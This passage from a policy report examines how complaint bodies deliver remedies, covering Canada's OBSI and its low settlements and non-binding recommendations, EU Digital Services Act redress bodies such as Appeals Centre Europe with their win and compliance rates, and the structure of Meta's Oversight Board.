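The survey has other limits. Only 17% of the people invited replied. The average age of those in the analysis was 59, two-thirds were men and 65% had a degree. This was a single survey, so it can't show whether fair treatment makes people accept a result or liking a result makes them remember the treatment as fair.

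People who lose may also feel cheated by a fair decision. *Expectations of a Leading Ombudsman Service* (Gill and McBurnie, 2024) describes research in which complainants expected too much, overestimated how favourably outsiders would see their case and played down evidence against it. It also cites Sharon Gilad's study of the Financial Ombudsman Service, whose interviews suggested that caseworkers spent far more effort on adjusting customers' expectations than on finding the correct answer. Some of that effort is necessary, but it can also persuade people to accept less than they are owed.

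### Do similar complaints get similar results?

A body can favour neither side overall and still give two customers with the same complaint different answers. There is little evidence on this. In the three years before Lloyd reported, ombudsmen overturned the investigator's view in between one in 11 and one in six of the cases that a customer or firm referred to them. Referred cases are probably harder than average, so the rate for all cases may be lower. But it may be higher than it looks if many customers who get a wrong answer never ask for an ombudsman.

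Lloyd accepted that two ombudsmen would not always reach the same conclusion on the same facts. He noted that few people complained to the service about inconsistency, but this is weak reassurance because hardly any customers know what happened to anyone else. The service gave its staff bands and examples for setting distress and inconvenience payments, for instance, but none of its quality checks looked specifically at whether staff applied them consistently. Almost 90% of these payments recorded in 2017/18 were for £500 or less.

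The service could cheaply test how much its ombudsmen differ by giving the same hundred closed files to five of them, working separately, and comparing their answers. Ombudsmen share training, guidance and managers, so they probably differ less than American securities arbitrators do, but nobody has measured how much less. The bill would give the chief ombudsman responsibility for all decisions, which may make them more consistent, though not necessarily right.

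The Australian evidence is also inconclusive. A 2021 Treasury review of the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA) concluded that it was broadly performing well, although some firms thought it acted as an advocate for complainants. The review relied heavily on submissions from interested parties, which show what annoys firms and customers but are poor evidence of whether a typical decision was correct.

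The Energy and Water Ombudsman New South Wales, which covers household utilities, has an independent review every five years. Gill and McBurnie carried out the 2024 review. In an accompanying literature briefing, they write that any such review is difficult because ombudsmen have taken on so many roles, from settling individual complaints to raising standards across an industry, that people disagree about what success would look like.

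In a large survey of people who had complained to Austria's public ombudsman, 36% were women, compared with 51% of the population. Only 5% were under 30, compared with 20%, and 37% had been in higher education, compared with 14%. Industry ombudsmen may have a different mix of users, but if theirs is similar, younger and less educated customers are missing out on remedies, however fairly the ombudsman treats the people who complain.

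## How often does a complaint end in a remedy?

Even with an impartial ombudsman, customers can miss out on a full remedy if they give up before their complaint gets that far, or if their bank pays only part of what the ombudsman recommends. In 2018, Canadian customers took more than 5 million complaints to their banks, according to Department of Finance Canada's *Consultation Document* (2021). They contacted the two outside complaint bodies about their banks just over 4,600 times. Those bodies investigated just over 500 complaints, about one for every 10,000 that the banks received. At the two bodies' uphold rates that year, roughly 150 customers won something.

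The banks themselves resolved some of the other customers' complaints. For FCAC's *Industry Review*, a study of the six largest banks, a polling firm surveyed 5,000 bank customers. Those who had complained said the bank resolved 76% of complaints at the first point of contact.

### Where complaints stop

At the time of the review, a complaint started with branch or call-centre staff. A dissatisfied customer could take it to the bank's complaints department, then to a senior complaints officer inside the bank, and only then to the outside body. The table combines the survey's resolution rates with drop-out rates from FCAC (2020) and Wealth Professional's *FCAC review finds deficiencies in banking complaints process*.

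| Stage | Complaints resolved there | Dissatisfied customers who went further |
|---|---|---|
| Branch or call centre | 76% | Fewer than 10% |
| Bank's complaints department | 43% | 35% |
| Bank's senior complaints officer | 34% | 32%, to an outside body |

At these rates, branches and call centres fail to resolve 1.2 million of 5 million complaints, and fewer than 120,000 of those reach the complaints department. The department fails to resolve about 68,000, and about 24,000 of these go on to the senior officer. The officer leaves about 16,000 unresolved, and about 5,000 of those customers contact an outside body. That is close to the actual figure of 4,600, though partly by luck, since some people contact an outside body before they have finished with their bank. By far the largest loss comes at the start, where more than a million unresolved complaints go no further than the branch or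 call centre.

Many of those people probably had weak complaints or had lost too little to think it worth pursuing, and the survey can't show how many were owed money. But Canadians seem to give up more readily than people elsewhere. *Independent Evaluation of Ombudsman for Banking Services and Investments (OBSI)* (2026), by the Australian consultancy crkhoury, estimates that Canadians take financial complaints to their ombudsman at between an eighth and a twenty-fifth of the rate in comparable countries. The reviewers had heard several explanations, including better service, a dislike of complaining and weak consumer law, and did not feel able to choose between them.

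### Why people give up

Most customers did not know the outside bodies existed. In OBSI's 2025 survey, only 14% of respondents had heard of it, up from 10% the year before. Firms must mention OBSI in their final letter to a complainant, but crkhoury found bank letters that omitted or misstated the deadline for taking a complaint to OBSI. Most banks also used to call their senior complaints officer an "ombudsman". FCAC avoided the word in its review because customers might think the officer was independent of the bank.

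Customers who persisted faced delays and had to repeat steps. FCAC found that the staff who handled initial complaints were often under pressure to make sales, and that some banks expected even the complaints department to look for opportunities to sell. One customer said, "They tried to sell me more stuff."

Since the rules changed in 2022, banks have had 56 days to deal with a complaint, after which the customer can go to OBSI. According to FCAC, a bank must also pass a complaint to a more senior employee after 14 days and give the customer a written decision. OBSI opened 683 banking cases in 2022 and 2,384 in 2023, before the big banks that had left it returned. More fraud may explain part of the rise, but its size suggests that many customers had been giving up on their complaints during the bank's own process.

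Some banks also discourage people from pursuing complaints by withdrawing their offers. OBSI told the regulator in 2025 that banks were increasingly doing this when customers came to it, or warning customers that they would. Suppose a bank offers $400 on a $1,000 complaint. About 30% of the banking cases that OBSI closed that year ended with a payment. A customer who takes that as her chance of getting the full $1,000 would expect an average of $300 from continuing, so she accepts the $400 even if her complaint is a good one. The bank can argue that it made the offer to end the dispute and owes nothing if the dispute continues. That argument is fair for a goodwill gesture, but not for money the bank already believes it owes.

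Time limits and scope account for fewer losses among people who do get in touch. OBSI excluded 5,186 complaints in 2025, but in 3,987 of them the firm had not yet had a chance to respond, so the customer could come back. Another 587 belonged with a regulator or some other body, and 256 challenged a commercial decision, such as the closure of an account. Only 97 came more than 180 days after the firm's final answer, and 74 concerned events the customer should have known about more than six years earlier. People who know they are too late may never apply, though, so these counts may understate the effect of time limits.

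OBSI can waive the 180-day limit, but crkhoury thought it did so too rarely. In one case it refused a woman who was a couple of days late, although she explained that she had eight children. In others, staff counted the six-year limit from the date the customer received a first account statement, without asking whether the customer could have spotted the problem in it.

OBSI closed 5,084 cases in 2025, and 1,538 of them ended in compensation or another remedy. In 323 of those, OBSI had rejected the complaint and the firm paid something as a goodwill gesture. The reviewers, who read 94 closed files, found cases where an investigator rejected a believable account because the customer had no document to support it. In 2025, 596 customers asked OBSI to reconsider, and it changed its conclusion in only six cases. The reviewers would have expected about 30, based on their work elsewhere.

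### When the firm can pay less

OBSI can still only recommend compensation. No firm refused a recommendation outright in 2025, but this doesn't show that firms paid in full. OBSI names a firm only if it refuses and the case stays unsettled, so a firm can avoid publicity by, for example, offering 60% of the recommended sum if the client accepts.

OBSI calls this a low settlement. Its figures for investment complaints from 2021 to 2025, which include any outright refusals, show that low settlements become more common as the sums grow:

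| Compensation recommended | Low settlements | Share of recommendations of that size | Share of the recommended money paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $10,000 | 0 | 0% | n/a |
| $10,001–$25,000 | 5 | 8% | 69% |
| $25,001–$50,000 | 4 | 12% | 64% |
| $50,001–$100,000 | 4 | 15% | 62% |
| Over $100,000 | 7 | 39% | 53% |
| All low settlements | 20 | n/a | 56% |

The 39% figure represents seven of about 18 cases, so it could easily have been 25% or 50%. But the steady rise makes sense, because a firm saves more by holding out over a large sum, and a client who has lost her savings is less able to risk ending up with nothing.

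One such client, whom OBSI calls Ms. Y, was a single mother of four who had put her life savings of $253,000 into an account that her adviser controlled. He moved the money into a high-risk fund that he also managed, and she lost more than $152,000. OBSI calculated that she would have lost only $8,697 in suitable investments, and recommended that the firm pay her $143,504. The firm offered $120,000, and she accepted. In a banking case, a couple agreed to a mortgage insurance premium of $33,790, then learned the day before closing that it would be $64,701. OBSI recommended that the bank repay the $30,911 difference. The bank offered half, and they accepted.

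crkhoury examined six recent low settlements and found OBSI's reasoning sound in all of them. In most, the lack of binding power had shaped the negotiation. Some firms seemed to be dragging the case out, and one complainant pleaded for a reasonable offer. OBSI also sent its written proposal to the firm and not to the client, and investigators didn't always tell the client what sum they considered fair. A client who doesn't know that OBSI thinks she should get $100,000 will find it hard to judge an offer of $60,000. OBSI has since agreed to send the proposal to both sides.

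Low settlements are uncommon. They made up nine of the 783 cases OBSI closed with a recommendation in 2025, and five of those were banking cases, where the sums are usually small. They also seem to be getting rarer. The *OBSI Joint Regulators Committee Annual Report for 2025* (CSA, 2026), from Canada's securities regulators, counts 50 in investment cases since 2018. About 30 of those fell in the first three years and 20 in the next five. Clients lost about $2.1 million in total. Twelve of the 28 firms involved settled low more than once. After regulators followed up, two firms made extra payments on three cases.

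These counts may miss some underpayments, because OBSI sometimes lowers its figure after discussion with the firm, and a case counts as paid in full if the firm pays the lower figure. Some of these reductions will be proper corrections based on new evidence, but others may reflect what the investigator thinks the firm will accept. The published figures don't show which are which.

### Decisions that bind only the firm

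In the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand and Malaysia, a financial ombudsman's decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it, but in Canada the firm can refuse to follow it. If a Canadian ombudsman decides that a customer should get $100,000 and the firm offers only $60,000, the customer can take the $60,000, hold out and perhaps get nothing, or go to court.

The power to bind a firm also affects settlements made before any decision, because a firm that expects to lose has less to gain from a low offer. But a customer who is tired of waiting may still accept less than the ombudsman would have awarded. The securities regulators have raised the same worry about OBSI's new pilot scheme for early settlements.

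crkhoury recommended in July 2026 that OBSI's decisions bind firms in every kind of complaint. The consultancy had recommended binding power in its own 2011 review, so it was not coming to the question fresh, but different reviewers reached the same view in 2016 and 2021. The money lost in low settlements is a modest part of the case for it. Over five years, banking and investment customers together received $824,134 less than OBSI recommended, while firms paid $5.8 million in compensation in 2025 alone. The larger gain would probably come from changing how firms negotiate and from persuading people that a complaint is worth making, but nobody has measured either effect.

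Investment Executive (2022), a trade newspaper, reported that the investment dealers' association thought OBSI's decisions inconsistent. The association also thought binding power would require fuller procedures and a right of appeal, which would make cases slower and more expensive. Compliance officers objected to OBSI judging fairness beyond the written rules. The strongest opposition came from small dealers in private investments, which are hard to sell or value. If OBSI upholds a complaint about such an investment, it may treat all of it as lost. In 2020 the average award against these dealers was $56,566, more than the $50,000 in spare working capital they must hold. Their association warned that binding decisions could make most of them uninsurable.

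The demand for an appeal is reasonable, since a body that can order a firm to pay $350,000 should be subject to review. The small dealers' argument is weaker. If a dealer can't afford to compensate a client it has wronged, the client bears the loss, which is a reason to require dealers to hold more capital or insurance. But the argument does show a limit of binding power, because a client can't collect from a firm with no money.

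In November 2023, Canada's securities regulators proposed letting OBSI make binding decisions on investment complaints, and they revised the plan in July 2025. OBSI would still investigate and make recommendations, but either side could then ask for a review that ends in a binding decision. Under CSA (2025), OBSI would appoint outside decision-makers to review recommendations of $75,000 or more. Consumer groups fear that this would weaken OBSI's independence and give firms another way to delay. crkhoury considered the review a useful check but wanted OBSI's senior staff to be allowed on the panels to keep decisions consistent.

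The rules were still not final in August 2026, when the regulators said they were "fully committed" to them, according to Investment Executive's *OBSI, chargebacks remain on CSA agenda*. Many provinces must also pass their own laws. Saskatchewan and New Brunswick have done so, and FAIR Canada's *Accountability Matters* explains that people in New Brunswick will be able to enforce OBSI's decisions like court orders. British Columbia is considering separate legislation, and Québec has its own mediation service. The plan would leave out banking, which accounted for 89% of the cases OBSI opened in 2025.

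### The most a body can recommend

OBSI can't recommend more than $350,000, a limit that dates from 2002. If it had kept pace with inflation, it would now be almost $600,000. In Canadian dollars, the equivalent limit is about $847,500 in Britain, $809,750 in Ireland, $622,500 in Australia and $405,675 in New Zealand.

OBSI's recommendations are not binding, and its low compensation limit further reduces what investors can recover. If bad advice costs an investor $500,000, OBSI can recommend at most $350,000, and if her firm pays 53% of that, the average in the largest low settlements, she gets about $186,000. An investor who foresees this may go to a lawyer instead, or do nothing, and so never appear in OBSI's records. crkhoury recommended a limit of $550,000 that rises with inflation every two years. OBSI (2026) broadly agreed, but replied that the change would need regulators' support and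 that it would first ask for the public's views. The 2021 reviewers had already recommended $500,000, but the limit stayed at $350,000.

### Corrections, apologies and changed practices

Money doesn't repair every harm. If a bank wrongly reports a missed payment to a credit bureau, the customer may have trouble getting a mortgage until someone corrects the record, and a $200 cheque won't help much. OBSI can recommend a correction, a letter of apology, reinstatement of a cancelled service or a letter explaining the mistake to the customer's creditors, but only 19 of the cases it closed in 2025 ended this way.

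crkhoury found one file in which a bank had made a mistake in the terms of a mortgage. OBSI told the customer that a lump sum was the only remedy available, although its own rules let it recommend "other action". The Australian and New Zealand schemes regularly require firms to change a fee, rewrite or cancel a contract, or stop enforcing a court judgment against a customer. OBSI agreed to use such remedies more, but noted that most customers and firms prefer money.

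None of these remedies helps other people harmed by the same practice. Suppose a bank charges 40,000 customers a monthly fee of $15 that their contracts don't allow. One of them complains and gets back $180 for the year. The other 39,999 have lost $7.2 million between them. They will get it back only if the bank decides to repay everyone or the ombudsman alerts a regulator that can make the bank do so.

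Ombudsmen call such a problem a systemic issue. OBSI must report potential systemic issues to regulators but has no mandate to investigate them itself. It reported three in 2025, including the withdrawn offers. It also found that banks were holding some customers liable for card fraud that happened while those customers were trying to report it. The third issue concerned an investment firm that had recorded clients' details inaccurately and understated the risk of their investments.

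Australia's ombudsman reported 105 systemic issues to regulators in 2024–25. Comparing that figure with OBSI's is a little unfair, because Australia and Canada define systemic issues differently, and because Britain's ombudsman formally reports even fewer issues than OBSI for its size but shares information with the regulator in other ways. OBSI's case files are better evidence that it reports too little. In them, crkhoury found a firm charging fees that its own terms did not allow, and scammers exploiting a known weakness in a firm's systems. Neither was on OBSI's internal list of problems it might report.

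For investment firms, the definition in OBSI's agreement with regulators refers to "multiple" complaints. Because so few complaints reach an outside body, waiting for a second one can mean missing a problem that affects thousands of people. The reviewers want a single complaint to be enough if the error looks likely to recur, and OBSI agrees. Some in the industry object that passing information to regulators makes an ombudsman less neutral. But a report doesn't harm a firm that has treated the customer properly, and the regulator still has to decide whether anything is wrong.

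A report doesn't guarantee a remedy either. In July 2026 the securities regulator was still investigating the firm that OBSI had reported in 2025. In banking, FCAC can supervise a bank's conduct but does not compensate customers (FCAC, 2026), so a report may end a bad practice without repaying the people it harmed.

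## What happens when the user picks the body and the platform pays?

Canadian banks could once choose the body that heard their customers' complaints, and American brokers still help to choose the arbitrator. The European Union gives the choice to users of online platforms instead. Under Article 21 of its Digital Services Act, which some proposals would extend to AI services, a user who disagrees with a decision by Facebook or TikTok can take it to any certified redress body that covers the dispute. The platform pays the body's fee but has no say over who decides. It is not required to carry out the body's decision, and some platforms rarely do.

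### How Article 21 works

In December 2025 a Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes complained to Appeals Centre Europe, a redress body in Dublin, because Facebook had removed a picture with blurred nipples, as Meta's rules require. The Centre's staff reviewed the picture under those rules and recommended that Meta restore it for adults only. Meta did so in March 2026, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026).

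Users can also complain about a suspended account, or about someone else's post that a platform left up after they reported it. They don't have to appeal to the platform first. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and up to 180 in complex cases.

A redress body needs a certificate from the regulator in the country where it is based. The certificate lasts up to five years and covers the whole EU, and the regulator can withdraw it. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* sets out the conditions for getting one. The body must be independent of platforms and complainants, including financially, and the pay of the people who decide cases must not depend on the result. Eleven bodies had certificates by September 2026.

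The platform pays all the fees if the user wins, and a user who loses owes the platform nothing unless she clearly acted in bad faith. *DSA decoded #8*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, explains that bodies therefore usually charge the platform whatever the outcome, and that the fee may not exceed what the case cost them. A body that charges this way earns the same whoever wins, much like Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service.

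The law's drafters intended a different arrangement. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment that Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran in 2018 and 2019. In a game that imitated content moderation, participants acting as platforms made more accurate decisions when users could appeal to an outsider. But the outsider's ruling was binding, and complainants paid a fee large enough to matter. The platform refunded that fee and paid the outsider only if the complaint succeeded.

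The Commission's 2020 draft used that fee model. The final law made the user's fee optional and nominal, and it made decisions non-binding because critics feared that binding ones would privatise the courts. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the law that passed.

Competition then removed the remaining user fees. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 charge but never collected it. An Italian body dropped its €10 fee, and Hungary's regulator abolished a similar one in March 2026. Sullivan and colleagues explain that a body that charges users will lose them to one that doesn't. They draw on their work with an association of platforms, which pay the bodies' fees, but their explanation is hard to fault.

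### What the first figures count

Few disputes reach a redress body. According to Commission figures reported by Agence Europe, users contested 165 million moderation decisions in two years, and 30% were reversed. In the first half of 2025, the outside bodies examined just over 1,800 disputes. If the 165 million were spread evenly over the two years, the bodies examined roughly one dispute for every 20,000 contested decisions.

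Many users never learn that the bodies exist. According to the ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), a position paper from an association of the certified bodies, one platform mentions them only to users who open a link labelled "Information for people in the EU".

Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, and about half were eligible. In an eligible case, it asks the platform for the disputed content. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour without reviewing the substance. If the post is still online, staff can sometimes review it through the user's link instead.

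The table breaks down the Centre's decisions by type. The suspension row is the total minus the other two types, so it includes a few complaints about pages and groups.

| What the user challenged | Decisions | Defaults | Reviewed | User won after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of the user's own content | about 1,800 | about 1,200 | about 600 | 52% |
| Content left up after a report | about 3,200 | about 1,100 | about 2,100 | 63% |
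| Suspension of the user's account | about 5,200 | about 5,100 | under 150 | 35% |
| All | 10,285 | 7,378 | 2,907 | 59% |

Users won 9,092 of the 10,285 decisions, or 88%. But 7,378 of those wins, about four in five, were defaults. Excluding defaults, users won 1,714 of 2,907 decisions, or 59%, the figure the Centre puts at the front of its report.

Even 59% is probably too high an estimate for all the complaints. The Centre reviewed about two-thirds of the complaints about content left up, where users did best, and hardly any about suspensions, where they did worst. If the defaults had gone the same way as the reviewed complaints of each type, users would have won about 620 of the defaults on removals, 690 on content left up and 1,790 on suspensions. Adding the 1,714 wins after review gives about 4,800, or 47% of all decisions.

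This estimate is rough because the rate for suspensions is based on fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 cases. Platforms may also hand over material mainly when they expect to win. If so, the complaints they ignored were stronger than the ones the Centre reviewed, and the true figure is above 47%.

User Rights, a body in Berlin, counts differently. Its figures here come from *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues. Two of the five authors work for User Rights and the other three for Tremau, which sells software and advice on content moderation. Both employers benefit if platforms take these bodies seriously, although the article openly reports the weak results.

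User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded, and in 72.1% of those where it reviewed the substance. The gap between these figures shows roughly how many proceedings never reached a review. If users won all the unreviewed ones, and *s* is the share that User Rights reviewed, then

0.721 × *s* + 1 × (1 − *s*) = 0.844

which gives *s* = 0.56. Out of 100 proceedings, then, User Rights reviewed about 56, and users won about 40 of them. They won the other 44 without a review.

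Those 44 probably mix two different outcomes, early reversals and defaults. Platforms reversed their own decision early in 35.8% of the cases User Rights completed, which gave users what they wanted. A user who wins by default gets only a decision in her favour, which the platform may ignore. Defaults were most common where a platform had restricted the user's content and should have supplied it for review. In those cases, 66% of decisions rested on missing information, and users won nearly all of them. The 66% covers only those cases, not User Rights' whole caseload. Because users can win when a platform fails to supply information, the 84.4% doesn't measure how often platforms get moderation wrong.

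### Do platforms carry out the decisions?

User Rights asks platforms what they did after each of its decisions. The platform's final handling of the content matched the decision in 64.9% of cases. The figure was almost 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta.

This measure includes cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so the platform didn't have to act. A second measure is how often complainants got what they asked for, through an early reversal or a decision that the platform carried out. This happened in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and under 7% at Meta. If the two measures cover the same cases, about half of Meta's matches were disputes it had won.

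Another figure is much more favorable to Meta. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, reported that by August 2025 Meta had implemented around half of Appeals Centre Europe's decisions in cases where it gave a response. This figure leaves out the decisions Meta never answered, so a platform that replied only when it agreed would score 100%.

The Centre still lacks consistent data on compliance, but what it has is discouraging. Three groups that campaign against hate speech sent it more than 1,000 complaints that it was able to review, and it ruled for them in 68%. Roughly 700 posts should have come down, but the Centre knows of only a handful that did. It also ruled against Meta in all 20 cases it had reviewed from a batch of complaints about racist comments on Instagram after a Champions League match in March 2026, but several of the comments stayed up.

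Canada's banking ombudsman can't bind firms either, but it can publicly name any firm that refuses to follow its recommendation. Naming Meta for leaving up another comment would do little to embarrass it.

The lack of binding authority probably also makes defaults more common. A British bank that ignores the ombudsman's request for documents risks losing a decision that it must carry out. A platform that ignores a request from Appeals Centre Europe will also lose, but it doesn't have to carry out the decision. It owes only the fee and avoids the work of finding the post. Some failures to cooperate are less deliberate. Platforms sometimes reply that they can't locate the content, and RTR, the Austrian body, reported that a complicated onboarding process hindered cooperation in about 44% of its admissible cases.

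Platforms must engage with the bodies "in good faith", but Freshfields notes that what this means in practice is still largely unclear. The ODS Network argues that a platform must tell the body whether it will carry out a decision and give specific reasons if it refuses. That is a modest demand, and it is difficult to see how silence could be good faith. The Network also wants platforms to carry out well-reasoned decisions unless they have compelling grounds not to, and it doesn't count disagreement with the outcome as a compelling ground. This would make decisions nearly binding, although the legislators chose not to make them binding.

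Thomas Hughes, who runs Appeals Centre Europe, argues in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (2026) that the decisions are valuable even though they aren't binding, because they push platforms to reconsider and reveal patterns that regulators can use. The Act requires the largest platforms to reduce the systemic risks their services create, and it lists carrying out these bodies' decisions as one way to do so. A regulator could therefore treat a low compliance rate as evidence against a platform. That might help future users, but not the person whose account is still suspended.

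### The platforms' objections

Privacy is one of several reasons platforms have given for not handing over material. By August 2025 Appeals Centre Europe had decided only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about YouTube, which had sent it no content. A YouTube spokesperson, in a story carried by Black Belt News Network, said the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards YouTube needed before it could share users' data. The two have since finalised a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has started to send content. This suggests that YouTube's concern was real and that a contract could settle it.

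The ODS Network replies that EU data-protection law already allows platforms to share what a dispute requires, so platforms shouldn't demand a separate agreement before cooperating. This argument is strongest for the disputed post. The bodies also want surrounding material, such as the thread around a comment, because a reviewer often can't judge the comment without it. But the thread contains posts by people who have no part in the dispute, so platforms have more reason to hesitate to share it.

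A second objection from platforms is that suspending someone for "behaviour" falls outside Article 21, which covers decisions a platform makes because "information" a user provided is illegal or breaks its terms. The bodies accept this for phishing, malware and fake engagement, but not for users suspended after several rule-breaking posts. They are surely right, because each strike against the account came from a post. The Network estimates that the platforms' broad reading of "behaviour" has excluded thousands of cases. Some refusals are template replies that name neither the post nor the rule.

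Platforms also argue that no dispute remains once a restriction has expired. The Network describes a user who posted about a candidate six days before an election. The platform took the post down the next day and put it back two days after the vote, then refused to take part because the restriction had ended. If that reasoning held, a platform could avoid review by keeping its restrictions short.

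The objection with the most money at stake is about cost. Platforms owe a fee when they default, and the bodies also charge when a platform reverses its decision after hearing about the complaint. Some platforms have refused to pay after reversing a decision. The bodies can fairly reply that they have already done some of the work by then, and some may charge a reduced fee.

Platforms also want to know how bodies set their fees. The Network replies that the certifying regulators check whether fees are reasonable, and that bodies shouldn't have to defend them to each platform case by case. It promises to publish average fees by type of case, but doesn't want bodies to justify their fees in their transparency reports. It is sensible for bodies not to negotiate each fee, because a platform that could dispute every invoice would have power over their income. But outsiders can't tell whether a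 fee reflects real costs unless somebody publishes those costs. Freshfields expects that platforms may challenge invoices in court, particularly those from for-profit bodies.

### Do bodies that compete for users favour them?

In 2021, while the law was still a draft, the German lawyers Daniel Holznagel and Jörg Wimmers objected that bodies competing for complainants would lean towards them. A body earns a fee for each case, and users decide where the cases go. A body with a reputation for siding with users should therefore attract more cases, even if it earns the same fee when the platform wins. The condition that reviewers' pay must not depend on the result doesn't remove this incentive, because the organisation still needs cases.

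Something similar seems to have happened in disputes over internet domain names, where trademark owners took most of their complaints to the two providers that ruled for them most often. But trademark owners and their lawyers bring many cases and can study the results. Most people suspended from Instagram will use a redress body once, and many struggle to find out that one exists.

A body's fee rules can make the problem worse. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), an Irish-certified body that opened in September, announced that platforms would pay the costs of decisions "found against them". If they pay nothing when they win, the body has a financial reason to rule for users. The 2020 draft had the same flaw.

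The high win rates don't show whether bodies favour users, because platforms make a lot of mistakes. Appeals Centre Europe ruled against platforms more than half the time, both when they had removed posts and when they had left posts up. A body that was just strict or just relaxed about speech would probably have a high rate for one and a low rate for the other. The Centre's rates could reflect a bias towards complainants, but they could also reflect platforms making both kinds of mistake.

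Other results count against a strong bias toward users. Users lost about two-thirds of the suspension disputes that the Centre reviewed, although suspensions were its most common complaint. They also lost 69% of the reviewed complaints about misinformation that a platform had left up. A body trying to please users would be unlikely to rule against them so often. The Centre and User Rights also turned away about half the disputes they received.

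Campaign groups are best placed to shop around, because they bring hundreds of cases and can compare results. If the Centre were favouring them to attract their cases, they should win more often than other complainants. The three groups that complained about hate speech won 68% of their reviewed cases, while all complainants won 70% of reviewed disputes about hate speech left online. The comparison is crude, since the groups may bring harder cases, but it shows no sign of special treatment.

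User Rights ruled for users in 72.1% of reviewed cases and Appeals Centre Europe in 59%. Informed users might prefer User Rights, but the gap doesn't show that it is biased, because the two bodies hear different disputes and may apply different standards. According to Freshfields, some bodies check only whether the platform applied the law or its own policy correctly, while others also seem to consider fundamental rights and due process.

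Regulators could test for bias by sending the same sample of closed disputes to several bodies without revealing the earlier results. The closest study so far is by HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse. Pairs of its lawyers checked each post and kept only those they judged very likely illegal, and HateAid then took 50 cases to four of the bodies. HateAid (2025) concluded that users still found redress hard to obtain, partly because platforms gave incomplete feedback or no reference number. That finding concerns access rather than bias, and because HateAid is a campaign group, its view of what is illegal isn't a neutral benchmark for the bodies' decisions.

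Sullivan and colleagues want to restore incentives for better complaints and call for empirical research on the fee structure. A refundable user fee would do little to improve complaints while defaults are so common. Appeals Centre Europe's overall win rate is 88%, so a user who paid €5 would get it back about nine times in ten and lose about 60 cents on average. The fee might still deter people who don't want to enter their card details, whether or not their complaint is good.

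### The money behind Appeals Centre Europe

Bias in the platform's favour is also a concern. Appeals Centre Europe started with a one-off grant from the Oversight Board Trust, through which Meta funds its own appeal panel, the Oversight Board. Hughes was that board's founding director. Meta's services also accounted for 82% of the eligible disputes the Centre received in the year to March 2026, so Meta probably provides most of its fee income. The Centre could be seriously harmed if Meta didn't pay its invoices for a few months.

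Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) describes the Centre as independent and not-for-profit, and the Irish regulator had to be satisfied that it was financially independent before certifying it. The Centre's rulings show no obvious favour to Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook. In disputes about content left up, it ruled against Instagram in 71% of reviewed cases, TikTok in 63%, Facebook in 55% and YouTube in 53%. This is only a weak test, because the complaints about each platform differ.

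### What the Commission has studied

Outside researchers carried out the European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which appeared on 13 November 2026. It covers which platform decisions users can challenge, how platforms and bodies exchange information, how platforms tell users about the bodies, what the bodies charge, and whether platforms carry out the bodies' decisions. The study draws on documents, legal analysis and consultations with bodies, platforms and regulators. It concludes that the system works but is still developing, and that its effectiveness depends on clearer law, more consistent procedures, better technical links and cooperation in good faith.

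The study doesn't assess whether the largest platforms comply with Article 21, and none of its five topics covers whether the bodies decide cases correctly. On 4 December 2026 the Commission asked the public for evidence on how the whole Act is working, including its redress bodies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

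## Can a body funded by one company hold that company to account?

Meta's Oversight Board, whose trust paid to set up Appeals Centre Europe, judges only Meta and gets its money from Meta. Its members can rule against Meta without risking their seats, but Meta decides what they may rule on and whether to keep funding the Board.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested "some sort of structure, almost like a Supreme Court" in April 2018, when the company was in trouble over Russian influence operations and the misuse of users' data. Meta's Oversight Board took its first cases in December 2020. The legal scholar Douek (2024) argues in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* that the Board's main purpose was to make people see Meta's decisions about speech as legitimate, and that improving those decisions was a fairly minor part of the plan.

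### How the Board is built

Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust and appoints the trustees. The trust set up a separate company, which employs the staff and signs the board members' contracts. The board's June 2025 bylaws make Meta's grants irrevocable, so Meta can't take money back after a ruling it dislikes.

Board members serve three-year terms, for nine years at most. Their terms renew automatically if they want to continue and have done the work in their contracts. Their colleagues can vote to remove them only for breaking the code of conduct, and removal needs a two-thirds majority, the approval of the company's managers and the consent of the trustees. A member who keeps ruling against Meta loses nothing, unlike a securities arbitrator, who gets less work after giving generous awards. The co-chairs are a little less secure, because the managers can remove them from that post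 without a Board vote.

Meta helped choose the Oversight Board's first members. Now a committee of members proposes candidates, the whole Board votes on them, and the managers appoint them. The charter provided for 40 members, but the Board had 20 in July 2026, according to its own description.

If Instagram removes a user's post about a protest, she has to appeal to Meta first. If she loses, she can appeal to the Board. A committee of Board members picks cases by majority vote, and Meta can also refer cases. Staff assign each standard case to a panel of five, normally at random, with at least one member from the region the post mainly affects. The panel applies Meta's rules and values, paying particular attention to human rights norms on free expression. The other members review the panel's draft decision, and a majority can send the case to a new panel. The Board aims to decide within 90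 days of announcing a case, or 30 if it is urgent.

Meta has promised to restore the post if the panel overturns its removal, and to treat identical posts in a similar context the same way. The charter provides no way to enforce that promise. The panel can also recommend changing the rule itself. Meta must respond publicly but can refuse to make the change.

Meta also set the limits on what the Board can hear. The Board cannot review private messages, Marketplace listings, anything on WhatsApp, or posts whose restoration could expose Meta to legal action. Meta judges which cases fall into this last group, though it must give the Board its reasons. At first users could appeal only when Meta had taken a post down. Since April 2021 they have also been able to challenge posts that Meta left up.

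### Few cases, many recommendations

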